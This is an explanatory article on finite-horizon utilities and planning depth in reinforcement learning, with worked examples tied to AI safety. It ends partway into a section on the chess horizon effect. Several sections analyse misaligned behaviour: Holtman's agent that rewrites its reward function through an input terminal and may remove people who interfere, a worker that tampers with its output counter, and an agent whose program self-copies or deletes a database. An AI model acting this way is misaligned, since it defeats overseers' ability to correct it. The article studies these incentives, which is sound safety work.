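# Finite-horizon utility and how far ahead an agent plans

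## Rewards, horizons and three things a horizon can limit

An agent with a finite-horizon utility judges its choices only by what happens within a limited number of steps. The idea comes from the mathematics of sequential decisions, where each choice changes the options that come next. It matters to AI safety because several of the behaviours that researchers worry about, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving an overseer to gain influence later, benefit a system only after a delay. A system that cared about nothing beyond its next few steps might have no reason to do these things. Whether that is right depends on what is short, because people use the word "horizon" for several different things.

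### The parts of a decision problem

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from numerical feedback. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The *state* is the robot's situation, simplified here to whether its battery is high or low. An *action* is what the robot does next, which can be searching for cans, standing still and waiting for someone to bring one, or returning to the charger. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. It gets one point per can, zero for returning to the charger, and minus three if the battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so what the robot does now affects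 the rewards it can get later.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, for example "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The *return* is the sum of the rewards that count. For an agent that counts T of them,

return = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)

where r(1) is the reward for the action the agent takes now, r(2) the reward for the action after that, and so on. T is the cutoff, or horizon. With T = 1, only the reward for the present action counts.

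The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. Suppose a search yields three cans on average, a wait yields one, and a search begun on a high battery leaves it low half the time. Take a robot with a low battery and T = 3. If it always waits, the value is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If it recharges when low and searches when high, the value is 0 + 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The last term is 1.5 because there is an even chance that the robot must spend its third step going back to the charger. An agent that counted only the first reward would wait, because waiting yields 1 and recharging yields 0.

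T counts steps, and a step has no fixed length. Sutton and Barto allow steps to be any successive stages of decision-making, and their examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school. Five steps could therefore take a few milliseconds or most of a career. Whether a cutoff of five is short for the people around the system depends on how long each step lasts.

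Many tasks also come in *episodes*, bounded stretches of interaction such as one game or one trip through a maze. In training, the system's score is the sum of its rewards up to the end of the episode, which may take a different number of steps each time. In the textbook treatment, each episode starts afresh, regardless of how the last one ended.

Papers number rewards differently, and an off-by-one error matters most when T is small. Sutton and Barto write the reward that follows the action at time t as R with the subscript t + 1, and note that many other authors use the subscript t. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sum the rewards from step 0 to step T, T + 1 in all, so "T = 1" in their formula covers two rewards. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, also sum T + 1 rewards,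 but they attach rewards to states, and the first belongs to the agent's current state, so no choice can change it. Their one-stage problem still involves a single action and its result, much as T = 1 does in the formula above.

### Where finite horizons came from

The mathematician Richard Bellman began working on "multistage decision processes" in the summer of 1949 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, after a colleague there suggested the subject. Dreyfus reprints Bellman's account in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. The field that grew up around such problems became known as operations research. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) gave the examples of planning production lines, scheduling patients at a clinic, replacing factory machinery and stocking department stores.

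Bellman's basic problem had N stages. The central observation was that once the first decision is made, what remains is a problem of the same kind with N − 1 stages, and the rest of an optimal policy has to be optimal for that smaller problem. For a sum of rewards, this gives

V(T, s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + the expected value of V(T − 1, s′) ], with V(0, s) = 0

where s is the present state and s′ the state to which the action leads. One solves the last step first and works backward. (Bellman's own version scored only the final state, so it lacks the term r(s, a).) Bellman called the process with an unbounded number of stages "fictitious", a device that is often useful for mathematical purposes. Much later work in reinforcement learning starts from the infinite case instead.

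Textbooks now sort agents by how far they look ahead. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agent Design Space*, distinguish four classes:

- A non-planning agent does not consider the future when it decides.
- A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead. A doctor who has time for one test and then a treatment has two stages to plan. The greedy agent is the simplest case, with one.
- An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead some finite number of stages without knowing the number beforehand. A robot on its way to a room may not know how many steps the trip will take, but it makes no plans for what it will do after it arrives.
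- An infinite-horizon planner plans to go on forever. The module that keeps a legged robot upright has to work this way, since there is no moment after which falling over would be fine.

Over an infinite run, the total reward can grow without limit, so any policy might look arbitrarily good or bad, as Boutilier and colleagues explain. The usual remedies are to give later rewards less weight (discounting) or to compare average reward per step. A task with an indefinite horizon fits a fixed T only if the maximum number of steps needed to reach the goal is known in advance.

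One machine can belong to several of these classes at once. In Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot, the balance module has an infinite horizon, the task of bringing someone coffee has an indefinite horizon, and the plan for the next few hours has a finite horizon.

### What can be short

Poole and Mackworth define the planning horizon as how far ahead the agent looks when it decides what to do. That definition does not separate what the agent cares about from how far ahead it calculates. For AI systems that learn, it also matters how training links an action to its later results.

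A horizon can limit **what the goal counts**. This is the T in the formula for the return. Boutilier and colleagues define it more generally. They assign a number, called a utility, to each complete history of the system, and the agent prefers histories with higher numbers. A utility has a finite horizon T if two histories that agree over the first T steps always receive the same number, however much they differ afterwards. An agent with such a utility is indifferent to a catastrophe at step T + 1. A sum of rewards is a special case of a utility over histories, and a somewhat restrictive one. For example, it cannot express the goal "never let mail sit for more than ten minutes" until the designer adds the waiting time to the state description.

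A horizon can limit **how deep the search goes**. Many systems simulate possible futures before acting, but only up to some point. A chess program might examine only six moves ahead, even though its objective is to win the game.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a controller for simulated robots that searches only a few steps ahead, although its goal is to maximize an infinite sum of discounted rewards. At each step, the controller tries out many short action sequences in a learned model of its surroundings. It scores each one by adding up the predicted rewards and a learned estimate of all the reward that will come after the sequence ends, so rewards beyond the search depth still count. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and searches again from its new state. The official search depth is three steps, according to *HaM-World* (2026), which presents a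 similar planner. Hansen and colleagues point out that without the added estimate, the result would be only locally optimal and probably not a solution to the full problem.

Designers keep the search short because a deeper search takes more computing time and compounds the model's prediction errors. Because of those errors, longer searches did not uniformly improve the return in *HaM-World*'s tests. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also adds a long-term estimate to its planner, expressly to prevent myopic plans. In one of its test environments, an agent that searched nine steps ahead reached good performance sooner than one that searched five, but the two ended at the same level. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) cites a theoretical result that a planner may benefit from using a different discount factor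 from the one its designers use to judge it.

**How far back training carries credit.** When a reward arrives, the training algorithm must determine which earlier actions to reinforce. Researchers call this temporal credit assignment, and Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. In their small example, only the agent's first move affects whether it reaches the rewarded square. The agent makes more moves before it gets there, but they don't change the outcome, so a method that credited only the last move would teach the agent nothing useful.

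Training with a short window can still credit an action for rewards that come after the window ends. Many methods score an action by the rewards of the next few steps plus the system's current estimate of everything after them, a technique known as bootstrapping. That estimate is learned from later rewards. For the can-collecting robot, the trip to the charger earns nothing, but it ends in a state with a high estimated value because past searches from there found cans. One-step training can therefore reinforce the trip. Rewards beyond the window are ignored only if the method leaves out the estimate and counts them as zero.

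MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a separate setting for each of these limits. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) gave it a reward only at the end of each board game, for a win, draw or loss, so its goal spans the whole game. Each search is limited to 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari video games. The researchers trained its value estimates on the final result in board games, and on a fixed number of rewards plus a bootstrapped estimate in Atari. When they cut the search in Atari to a single simulation, which amounts to acting straight from the learned policy, the system still played well. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training. Search made much more difference in Go.

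Knowing that a system "has a short horizon" is not enough to judge its safety, because the limit could be on its goal, its search or its training credit. An agent with a short-horizon goal has no reason of its own to prefer one distant future to another. If only its search is short, a learned estimate can still lead it to choose actions that bring reward long after the search ends. Those actions could include avoiding shutdown, if that led to more reward in training. For example, MuZero with one simulation per move would look short-sighted on any test of search depth, but it still plays for the score of the whole game. Short training credit is harder to interpret because it limits which actions training reinforces but does not by itself tell us what goals the resulting system has.

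"Time horizon" has another meaning in measurements of AI capability, where it refers to the length of task a model can finish, usually expressed as the time a skilled person would need. This is separate from how far ahead the model's goals extend, because a model that can complete a day's programming work might have no goals about what happens afterwards, and a much weaker model might have a goal that spans centuries but no means of advancing it.

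### Reward and utility

So far the reward has stood for what the agent wants. Sutton and Barto build this into their framework with the reward hypothesis, the claim that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. They write, "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." This comes close to describing the code of a program that calculates returns explicitly and picks the largest, but it is an assumption when applied to a trained neural network.

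In training, some process outside the network computes a reward, and the learning algorithm uses it to adjust the network. The utility that the finished system pursues, if it pursues one at all, is whatever its choices tend to promote. Training pushes this utility toward the reward in the situations it covers, but the two may differ elsewhere. Suppose the can-collecting robot was trained only in offices where all the cans were in the kitchen. A robot that sought out cans and a robot that sought out kitchens would have earned the same rewards, so the trainers could not tell from the rewards alone which one they had.

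A badly chosen reward is a different problem. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even if that loses the game. The program pursues its reward, but the reward doesn't match what the designer wanted. This is one form of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. The textbook also assumes that an agent can't change at will how its reward is computed, which is false for a system that can tamper with its own reward.

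Reward and utility can also differ in their horizons. If trainers score the robot over ten-step episodes, the reward covers only those ten steps. The robot's own goal may stop there too, but it may just as well be about something lasting, such as an office free of cans, if pursuing that goal earned as much reward within the ten steps.

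## The greedy agent, which counts one reward

With the cutoff at T = 1, the return is a single reward, and the agent's policy is

action = argmax over a of E[ r(1) | s, a ]

Here s is the present state, E is the expected value, and "argmax" gives the action a that makes the expression largest. The formula is Bellman's recursion with one stage left. V(0, s′) is zero for every next state s′, so all states are worth the same to the agent after the step.

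Discounting can also produce the greedy agent. A designer can keep the whole sum and multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so that the agent maximises r(1) + γr(2) + γ²r(3) + … When γ = 0, only r(1) remains. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic". It matches the T = 1 agent only when γ is exactly 0, because any larger γ gives every later reward some weight, and a large enough later reward can then outweigh the present one.

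### What it ignores and what it exploits

A greedy agent never gives up reward now for a larger reward later. If one action yields 1.001 now and another yields 1, it takes the first, even if the second would bring a million on the next step. Poole and Mackworth use the example of a dog in *Planning Horizon*, a page of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*. A dog that hears its owner call has to turn round and start running before it gets any reward. A greedy dog would stay where it was if staying were even slightly more pleasant.

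The same rule makes the agent ignore later losses. It will take the reward of 1.001 even if that action wrecks its own machinery a step later. When two actions give the same immediate reward, the formula doesn't favor either, so the agent may take one that has enormous later effects.

Within the step, though, the agent is as thorough as its abilities allow, and it weighs any risks that fall there. When the can-collecting robot's battery is low, a search yields three cans if the battery lasts and loses three points if it runs flat, and either result arrives within the same step. If the battery has an even chance of lasting, searching is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, so the greedy robot waits for its one can instead. If the battery lasts nine times in ten, searching is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4, so the robot searches. It still never recharges. In the even-chance case, once its battery is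 low, it waits forever at one can per step, while a robot that recharges when low and searches when high averages two.

The formula doesn't limit how well the agent predicts. If its reward depends on what a person types at the end of the step, the agent benefits from an accurate model of that person, and from flattery or lies that work quickly enough. It can also hack its reward, if the hack increases the reward before the step ends.

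### Paperclips and the input terminal

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives an example in which counting one more reward changes what the agent does. The agent has an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function while it runs, to correct mistakes in the first version. The initial reward function counts the new paperclips made in each step. The agent can either make 10 paperclips and leave the terminal alone, or use its actuators to enter a new reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step whatever happens. If it enters the new function, it makes no paperclips in that step.

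| Action | Reward now | Reward next step | Total for T = 1 | Total for T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | 10 | at most 20 |
| Rewrite the reward function | 0 | 10^10000 | 0 | 10^10000 |

The agent makes paperclips when T = 1 and takes over the terminal when T = 2. Holtman's own comparison uses the two-step totals, with the second reward discounted by γ. Rewriting has the higher total for any γ above roughly 10^−9999, so no discount factor that a designer would normally choose has the same effect here as a hard cutoff after the first reward.

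Holtman adds that the far-sighted agent has a strong incentive to remove any people who might get in its way. Even a 1% chance of winning the fight would be enough, since 1% of 10^10000 is far more than 20. The greedy agent gives the larger reward no value, however likely it is, because it comes one step too late for it to count.

That result depends on when the agent reads its reward function. In Holtman's model, the agent reads the function from the terminal at the start of each step, and that function scores the step, so a new function applies only from the next step on. If the system instead read the terminal at the end of the step, rewriting the function would give a reward of 10^10000 in that same step, and the greedy agent would do it too.

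The greedy agent also has no reason to protect the terminal. Holtman raises a related worry about a different agent, one that ignores any future change in the terminal's signal when it plans. That agent might still take the terminal apart to make paperclips from the metal. The greedy agent would do the same if the scrap yielded an eleventh paperclip within the step.

### Greedy on reward and greedy on value

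Computer scientists also use "greedy" for agents that look one step ahead but care about everything after it. Such an agent follows a different formula:

action = argmax over a of E[ r(1) + γV(s′) | s, a ]

V(s′) is an estimate of all the reward that will follow from the next state. Both agents search one step ahead, but only the first ignores the reward that comes after that step.

In an exercise from Sutton and Barto's chapter, an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops that begin and end at the same place. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. An agent greedy on reward always goes left and averages 0.5 per step, while going right would average 1. It would still go left if the 2 were 2,000, so there is no limit to how much reward a greedy agent can miss.

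With the correct values for γ = 0.9, the agent goes right even though it looks only one step ahead. The state halfway round the right loop is worth about 10.5, and the one halfway round the left loop about 8.5. Going right therefore scores 0 + 0.9 × 10.5, or about 9.5, while going left scores 1 + 0.9 × 8.5, or about 8.7. Sutton and Barto explain that the optimal value function already accounts for the rewards from all future behaviour, so a greedy choice based on it is optimal in the long run.

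Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, finds this design in several fields that developed largely separately. The backgammon program TD-Gammon and DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, both search some moves ahead and then apply a learned evaluation to the positions they reach. Engineers do much the same in model predictive control, the approach behind the robot controller in *TD-MPC2*. They usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and call the estimate at the end of the plan the terminal cost.

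Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* that a controller with an exact terminal cost makes the same choices as an infinite-horizon planner. This holds for any horizon of one step or more, as long as the discount factor is the same throughout and no constraints apply beyond the horizon. *Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-based Models via Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves a similar result for steering generative models, which turn random noise into data step by step. Steering by the true value function is globally optimal even with the shortest possible horizon, whereas steering by the plain objective at that horizon fails to look ahead.

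In practice nobody has the exact function, but an approximation can still help. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) gives the cleanest comparison, between two controllers with the same short horizon, model and disturbances. One counts everything after the horizon as zero, and the other uses a learned terminal cost. The learned cost reduced the tracking error by 77% to 86% across five runs, with a mean of about 81%. Hamze and colleagues' truck controller plans only three steps at a time through simulated highway traffic. With a learned terminal cost, it had no collisions and the lowest cost of any configuration they tried, including one with the terminal cost set to zero.

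*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect on a single choice. A robot has two routes around an obstacle that look equally good within the range of its search. Beyond that range, one route runs through a puddle that would lower the robot's return. The robot takes the dry route because its learned estimate covers what the search doesn't reach.

A chess program usually gets its only reward at the end of the game, so a program that was greedy on reward would play at random until it could give checkmate in one move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a program that doesn't search when it plays. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave about 15 billion examples. They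 then trained a neural network to predict those estimates. To play, the program scores every legal move with the network and picks the move with the highest score.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero solved using 400 search simulations per move (95.6%). A puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was right. The foresight came from Stockfish's searches, which the network had learned to approximate.

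The same program scored only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) uses "master" rather than "grandmaster" for networks of this kind, because nobody has tested them in slow games. It also cites evidence that one such network has learned to look ahead to future moves internally. "Searchless" therefore means that the program around the network does no search, though the network itself may do some looking ahead.

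An explicit search still helps when the estimate is imperfect. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero's value network alone had a rating of 1992, while the full program, with search, had a rating of 2470. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, the figures were 2418 and 2858. Bertsekas says AlphaZero doesn't play straight from its trained network because the network is inaccurate.

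The searchless program also had an odd weakness in positions it had nearly won. Several moves would score close to 100%, so it might start on one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and sometimes let the win slip. Ruoss and colleagues had to bring Stockfish back to choose among the top moves in such positions. An agent that is indifferent between two moves can keep switching plans without finishing one, even when its estimates extend to the end of the game.

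Suppose Holtman's agent added an accurate value estimate V to its immediate reward. Making paperclips would score 10 plus the modest value of a future in which the reward function still counts paperclips. Rewriting the function would score 0 plus a value of at least γ × 10^10000. The agent would therefore take over the terminal, even though it searches no further ahead than the agent that made paperclips. The estimate can come from a person who scores each action by how well they expect it to turn out. The agent then relies on that person's foresight, an arrangement known as approval reward.

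### When one step is enough

A greedy agent sometimes does as well as one with a longer horizon. If its actions affect only the immediate reward and not later states, there is no trade-off between now and later, and, as Sutton and Barto note, it can maximise the whole sum by maximising each term separately.

The standard model of this situation is the contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) defines it as a series of rounds. In each round, the agent sees a context, picks an action (an "arm") and receives a reward that depends on both. The next context comes from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the agent did. A website that picks a headline for each new visitor fits the model, as long as the headlines don't change who visits next or what they like. If the headlines do change either,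 the current choice affects later states, and the greedy policy may no longer be the best.

All this assumes that the agent knows the expected reward of each arm. If it has to learn them, trying an unfamiliar arm may reduce its reward now but provide information that helps only later, and a greedy agent won't make that trade. Slivkins and colleagues describe a classic failure. Suppose every arm gives a reward of either 0 or 1, and the agent has tried each arm once. The best arm happened to give 0 and a worse one gave 1. The agent now picks the worse arm, whose average will always stay above zero because of that first success. The best arm's average stays at zero, so the agent never tries it again.

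They worked out exactly when this can happen, for problems with a finite set of possible reward functions. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less total reward the agent gets than if it always chose the best arm. The greedy agent is safe if learning the true average of any inferior arm is enough to show that the arm is inferior. Suppose the agent knows that the averages of two arms add up to 1. If it keeps pulling one arm and the average settles at 0.3, the other must average 0.7, so the agent switches. Without a property like this, the agent has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck on the wrong arm forever, so its expected regret keeps growing in proportion to time.

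Most of the bandit problems that interest researchers lack that property, but some contextual bandits have it. When the contexts are diverse enough and rewards depend on them linearly, the greedy learner succeeds without exploring on purpose. This is plausibly because different contexts make different arms look best, so the agent tries them all anyway. To keep a system greedy and still have it learn well, a designer may need to supply the exploration from outside, for example by having it act at random now and then.

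### How much fits into one step

Each example so far has set its own step length. In Sutton and Barto's driving example, the driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, forces on the tyres, or decisions about where to go. If each action is a tenth of a second of moving the pedals and wheel, a greedy agent gets no benefit from braking for a bend two seconds away. If the action is "drive to the airport" and the reward comes on arrival, a greedy agent brakes for every bend on the way, because it would lose the reward it is counting if it crashed.

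This can be made exact. Bundle k short steps into one long one, and let each action be a program that decides what to do at every short step, depending on what has happened so far. The reward for the long step is the sum

r(1) + r(2) + … + r(k)

An agent that picks the program with the highest expected reward is greedy, with T = 1. It is also choosing the best policy for k short steps, so it behaves identically to an agent with T = k. T alone therefore does not describe how far ahead an agent plans.

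What Holtman's agent does can depend heavily on how much one action covers. Suppose its world stays the same, but one action can be a program that covers two of the original steps. "Make paperclips twice" then gives a reward of at most 20, while "rewrite the reward function, then carry on" gives 10^10000, so an agent that counts one reward takes over the terminal.

The same goes for a software agent that has "write this program and run it" among its actions. If the reward arrives when the program finishes, everything the program does happens within a single step. The program could run for a month, open accounts, hire people and copy itself to other machines. A greedy agent would have reason to write it that way if those things raised the expected reward. The agent would need to be very capable to write a program like this that worked, but it wouldn't need a longer horizon.

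Whether a greedy agent gains from planning its action's effects depends on when the reward arrives. Suppose the agent writes a program, and a reviewer scores the text before anyone runs it. The program's effects then come after the cutoff, so the agent gains nothing from planning them, but they still happen. A program that scored well for tidy code could delete a database an hour later.

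## Raising the cutoff: when a longer plan becomes worth making

A greedy agent rejects any plan that begins with a sacrifice, because the reward that would make up for it comes after the cutoff, T. Raising T lets the agent count that reward. The plan becomes worth making once its total reward before the cutoff is greater than what the agent could get by doing something else in the same steps. Backward induction is the standard way to find the value of T at which this happens.

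### Working backward from the last step

Backward induction applies Bellman's recursion one step at a time, starting at the end. Let V_n(s) be the most reward the agent can expect from state s when n steps remain. V_0 is zero in every state. V_(n+1)(s) is the highest sum of immediate reward and expected V_n of the next state that any action in s can give. Repeating this step gives V_1, V_2, and so on up to V_T. At each stage the agent only has to compare its current actions, because V_n already accounts for the best way to continue.

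Backward induction takes much less computation than checking every sequence of actions. Three actions over 15 steps make more than 14 million possible sequences, whereas backward induction makes 15 passes over the states and compares three actions in each state.

Every pass also produces a best action for each state, and that action can change from one pass to the next. A finite-horizon policy is therefore one table of actions for each number of steps left. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, defines "runtime limited" agents this way, with a discount factor on the later rewards. The recursion also lets Holtman prove by induction that a safety mechanism works over any number of steps, by showing that the required property holds with no steps left and that if it holds with n steps left, it also holds with n + 1.

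### A worker, a machine and an output counter

Suppose an artificial worker gets its reward from a counter that records its output. Ordinary work yields a reward of 1 per step. The worker can instead spend 3 unrewarded steps building a machine, after which every step yields 2. It can also spend 10 unrewarded steps tampering with the counter, after which every step yields 5.

We can work out the worker's choices backward from the last step. With one step left, the worker does ordinary work for a reward of 1, or earns 2 if it already has a finished machine. If the machine is one step short of completion, the worker leaves it unfinished, because finishing it would bring no reward before time runs out.

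If the machine needs one more step and two steps remain, finishing it gives 0 and then 2, while ordinary work gives 1 and then 1, so the worker is indifferent. If three steps remain, finishing it gives 0 + 4 = 4 and doing ordinary work first gives 1 + 2 = 3, so the worker finishes the machine. In general, a machine that needs k more steps is worth finishing only if more than 2k steps remain.

A worker that has not started building needs three steps to finish the machine, so it builds only if more than six steps remain. With seven left, one building step gives 0 now and leaves six steps, two of which are needed to finish the machine, so the remaining steps are worth 2 × (6 − 2) = 8. One step of ordinary work gives 1 and leaves six steps worth 6, for a total of 7.

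Mixing the plans does no better than following the best one from the start. If a worker is going to build the machine, delaying by a step gains 1 from ordinary work but loses 2 at the end of the horizon, so it builds at once. Delaying the tampering by a step gains at most 2 and loses 5. The returns over T steps are therefore T for ordinary work, 2(T − 3) for building the machine and 5(T − 10) for tampering with the counter, or zero if the unpaid steps take up the whole horizon.

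| T | Ordinary work | Machine | Counter | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | work |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | work |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | work or machine |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | 0 | machine |
| 14 | 14 | 22 | 20 | machine |
| 15 | 15 | 24 | 25 | counter |
| 20 | 20 | 34 | 50 | counter |

The worker does ordinary work when the cutoff T is 5 or less, is indifferent at T = 6, builds the machine when T is from 7 to 14, and tampers when T is 15 or more.

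These switching points depend on the alternatives. Take a plan that pays p per step after d unpaid steps, and a rival that pays a smaller amount q after e unpaid steps. The first plan wins when

T > (pd − qe) / (p − q)

provided both plans have begun to pay. For the counter against the machine, this is (50 − 6) / 3, or about 14.7. Against ordinary work alone it is 50 / 4 = 12.5. Without the machine, the worker would therefore start tampering at T = 13. The better honest option holds it off for two more steps.

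The size of the reward has a limited effect on the cutoff, T, at which tampering begins. If the altered counter gave a reward of 1,000 per step instead of 5, tampering would begin at T = 11 instead of 15. Even a larger reward could not lower this to T = 10, because all of it would come after the cutoff.

The cutoff also depends on the worker's starting point. A worker that already has the machine gives up 2 per step while it tampers, so it needs T = 17 for tampering to be worthwhile. If someone else has already done six of the ten tampering steps, a worker without a machine needs only T = 6.

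Now suppose tampering takes one step. Its return is then 5(T − 1), which exceeds the return from ordinary work whenever T is at least 2. At T = 2, the returns are 5 and 2. The worker never builds the machine, because tampering is faster and yields more. Only a cutoff of T = 1 prevents tampering, and it also rules out the machine. A cutoff excludes plans based on how long they take to produce a return, regardless of how much harm they do.

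In the original example, a designer who chose a cutoff between 7 and 14 would get the useful long plan without the harmful one. That range exists only because tampering is slow, and it shrinks as the worker gets faster at tampering. If tampering takes six steps, the machine is the sole best plan only at T = 7, and if it takes five or fewer, there is no such cutoff. A cutoff could therefore become unsafe as the worker becomes more skilled, even if T and the worker's goal stay the same.

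### When a longer horizon stops changing the decision

A designer might raise the cutoff gradually and watch what the worker does. The worker would build the machine at all eight cutoffs from T = 7 to T = 14, then switch to tampering at T = 15.

Research on energy storage defines precisely when a planning horizon is long enough. A battery operator commits to a schedule for a short period, such as the next 24 time steps, but plans over a longer one. *How long is long enough?* (2024) calls the longer period a "forecast horizon" if the committed decisions would also be optimal in the infinite-horizon problem, regardless of prices after the period ends. Any longer planning period then also qualifies. The shortest period that qualifies is the minimum forecast horizon.

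The condition about later prices is hard to meet, and the worker's eight unchanged decisions do not meet it. The choice was stable over the cutoffs tried, but whether it stays stable at longer cutoffs depends on later rewards. From T = 15, the worker's first action stays the same at every longer cutoff, but we know this only because the example has no fourth plan.

*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses a different measure, the "effective planning horizon", which is the length beyond which even perfect information about the future adds no profit. An operator can use it to judge when more lookahead would waste computing time. For an agent in an open-ended environment, nobody has a complete list of the future rewards, so if its performance stops improving as its horizon lengthens, that is weak evidence that an even longer horizon would change nothing.

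### A chain one step too long

If the worker's unpaid stretch is as long as its horizon, the plan returns nothing. In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze (2026) prove a theorem about this kind of failure for planners that choose experiments. A laboratory may have to build an instrument before it can make the measurement that settles a question, and building the instrument answers nothing by itself.

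In one model, a planner wants to learn the value of a hidden bit, which is initially equally likely to be 0 or 1. A noisy probe costs 1 and gives the right answer with probability (1 + g)/2, where g measures the strength of the signal. A precise probe also costs 1 and is always right, but the planner can use it only after completing d + 1 construction steps in a fixed order. The planner rates each action by the information it could yield within d steps, relative to its cost.

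At the start, no sequence of d actions can complete the chain, let alone use the precise probe. The first construction step therefore gets the same rating as an action that uses resources and achieves nothing. The probe that uses few resources gets a higher rating because it yields some information, however little. The planner uses that probe, faces the same comparison at the next step, and never starts building.

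The cost of this has no upper limit, because the number of cheap probes needed grows in proportion to 1/g². With g = 0.02, a cheap probe is right 51% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence takes roughly 3,300 of them on average. If the planner looks three steps ahead and each construction step costs 3, building the chain and using the precise probe costs only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13. A weaker signal increases the number of cheap probes needed but doesn't change the cost of building the chain and using the precise probe.

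Any fixed lookahead is too short for some chain, but a long enough lookahead can handle any given chain. Hassoon and Dredze tested this on simulated circuits, with chains of one to four construction steps and lookaheads of one to five. For all five circuits in every combination, the planner succeeded exactly when the lookahead covered the whole chain plus the final measurement.

In a separate test with a two-step chain, a planner that rated only immediate information built nothing and failed in all 100 circuits. A planner that also estimated what it would take to acquire the missing tools succeeded in all 100. When measurements that didn't require the tools were informative, the first planner succeeded too.

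Occasional random actions were a poor substitute for foresight. A planner that acted at random 10% of the time, with ten times the usual budget, reached the goal in every circuit at the signal strength where the planner without foresight had failed. But it spent 11 to 19 times as much as the planner that estimated the cost of missing tools. When the signal was a quarter as strong, it failed in every run, and with many useless tools available it built up to 24 tools on average, most of them useless. Searching every sequence of actions worked, but the search grew quickly. With 11 possible actions, looking two steps ahead meant examining 135 positions, and looking four steps ahead meant examining 18,661.

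A search that sampled random futures up to 18 steps long did find the chains. It needed 300 simulations per decision for a chain of two and 3,000 for a chain of five. It also needed a model of which tools unlock which measurements, which Hassoon and Dredze provided. They designed their test problems to expose the failure and do not claim that chains like these are common in real research.

An agent with a short lookahead could still assemble the accounts, money and computing power for a long scheme, because the theorem covers only construction steps that yield nothing within the horizon. Money and computing power are useful for many ordinary tasks, so the agent may have a short-term reason to acquire them. And if someone else has already built most of the chain, the rest may fit within the agent's lookahead.

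### When looking further ahead makes things worse

A longer cutoff can also lead an agent to a worse total. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training agents on one step at a time, gives a three-step problem in which the agent goes up or down and then follows a fixed path. An agent that counts one reward goes up and ends with a total of 91, while an agent that counts two rewards goes down and ends with −91.

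The totals come out this way if, for example, the upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the lower path gives −1, 10 and −100. Going up has the higher total after one step, going down has the higher total after two (9 to −9), and going up has the higher total after all three. An agent that plans perfectly over all three steps can never do worse than one with a shorter horizon, but an agent that plans over two steps can do worse than one that plans over one.

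Farquhar and colleagues conclude that an agent that looks M steps ahead can still carry out a reward hack longer than M steps if the preparation happens to earn reward within M steps. Suppose each of the worker's ten tampering steps earned 1.1, perhaps because adjusting the counter was logged as maintenance. A greedy worker would take all ten because each earns more than ordinary work. It would then have a counter that gave 5 per step, without having planned for it.

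Because of this possibility, they cannot prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks. They argue that stumbling into a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, because long strategies that look good but are bad are hard to find without planning. This argument is convincing for an elaborate scheme whose early steps lower the agent's short-term utility, but less so when the early steps are ordinary useful work, such as getting broader access to a computer system to finish a task.

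#### The horizon effect

Chess programs are the classic example of how cutting off a search can cause errors. The simplest programs search a fixed number of half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and then score the resulting positions. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, used the name "Horizon Effect" for the errors that arise from combining the scoring rule with the rule for ending the search.

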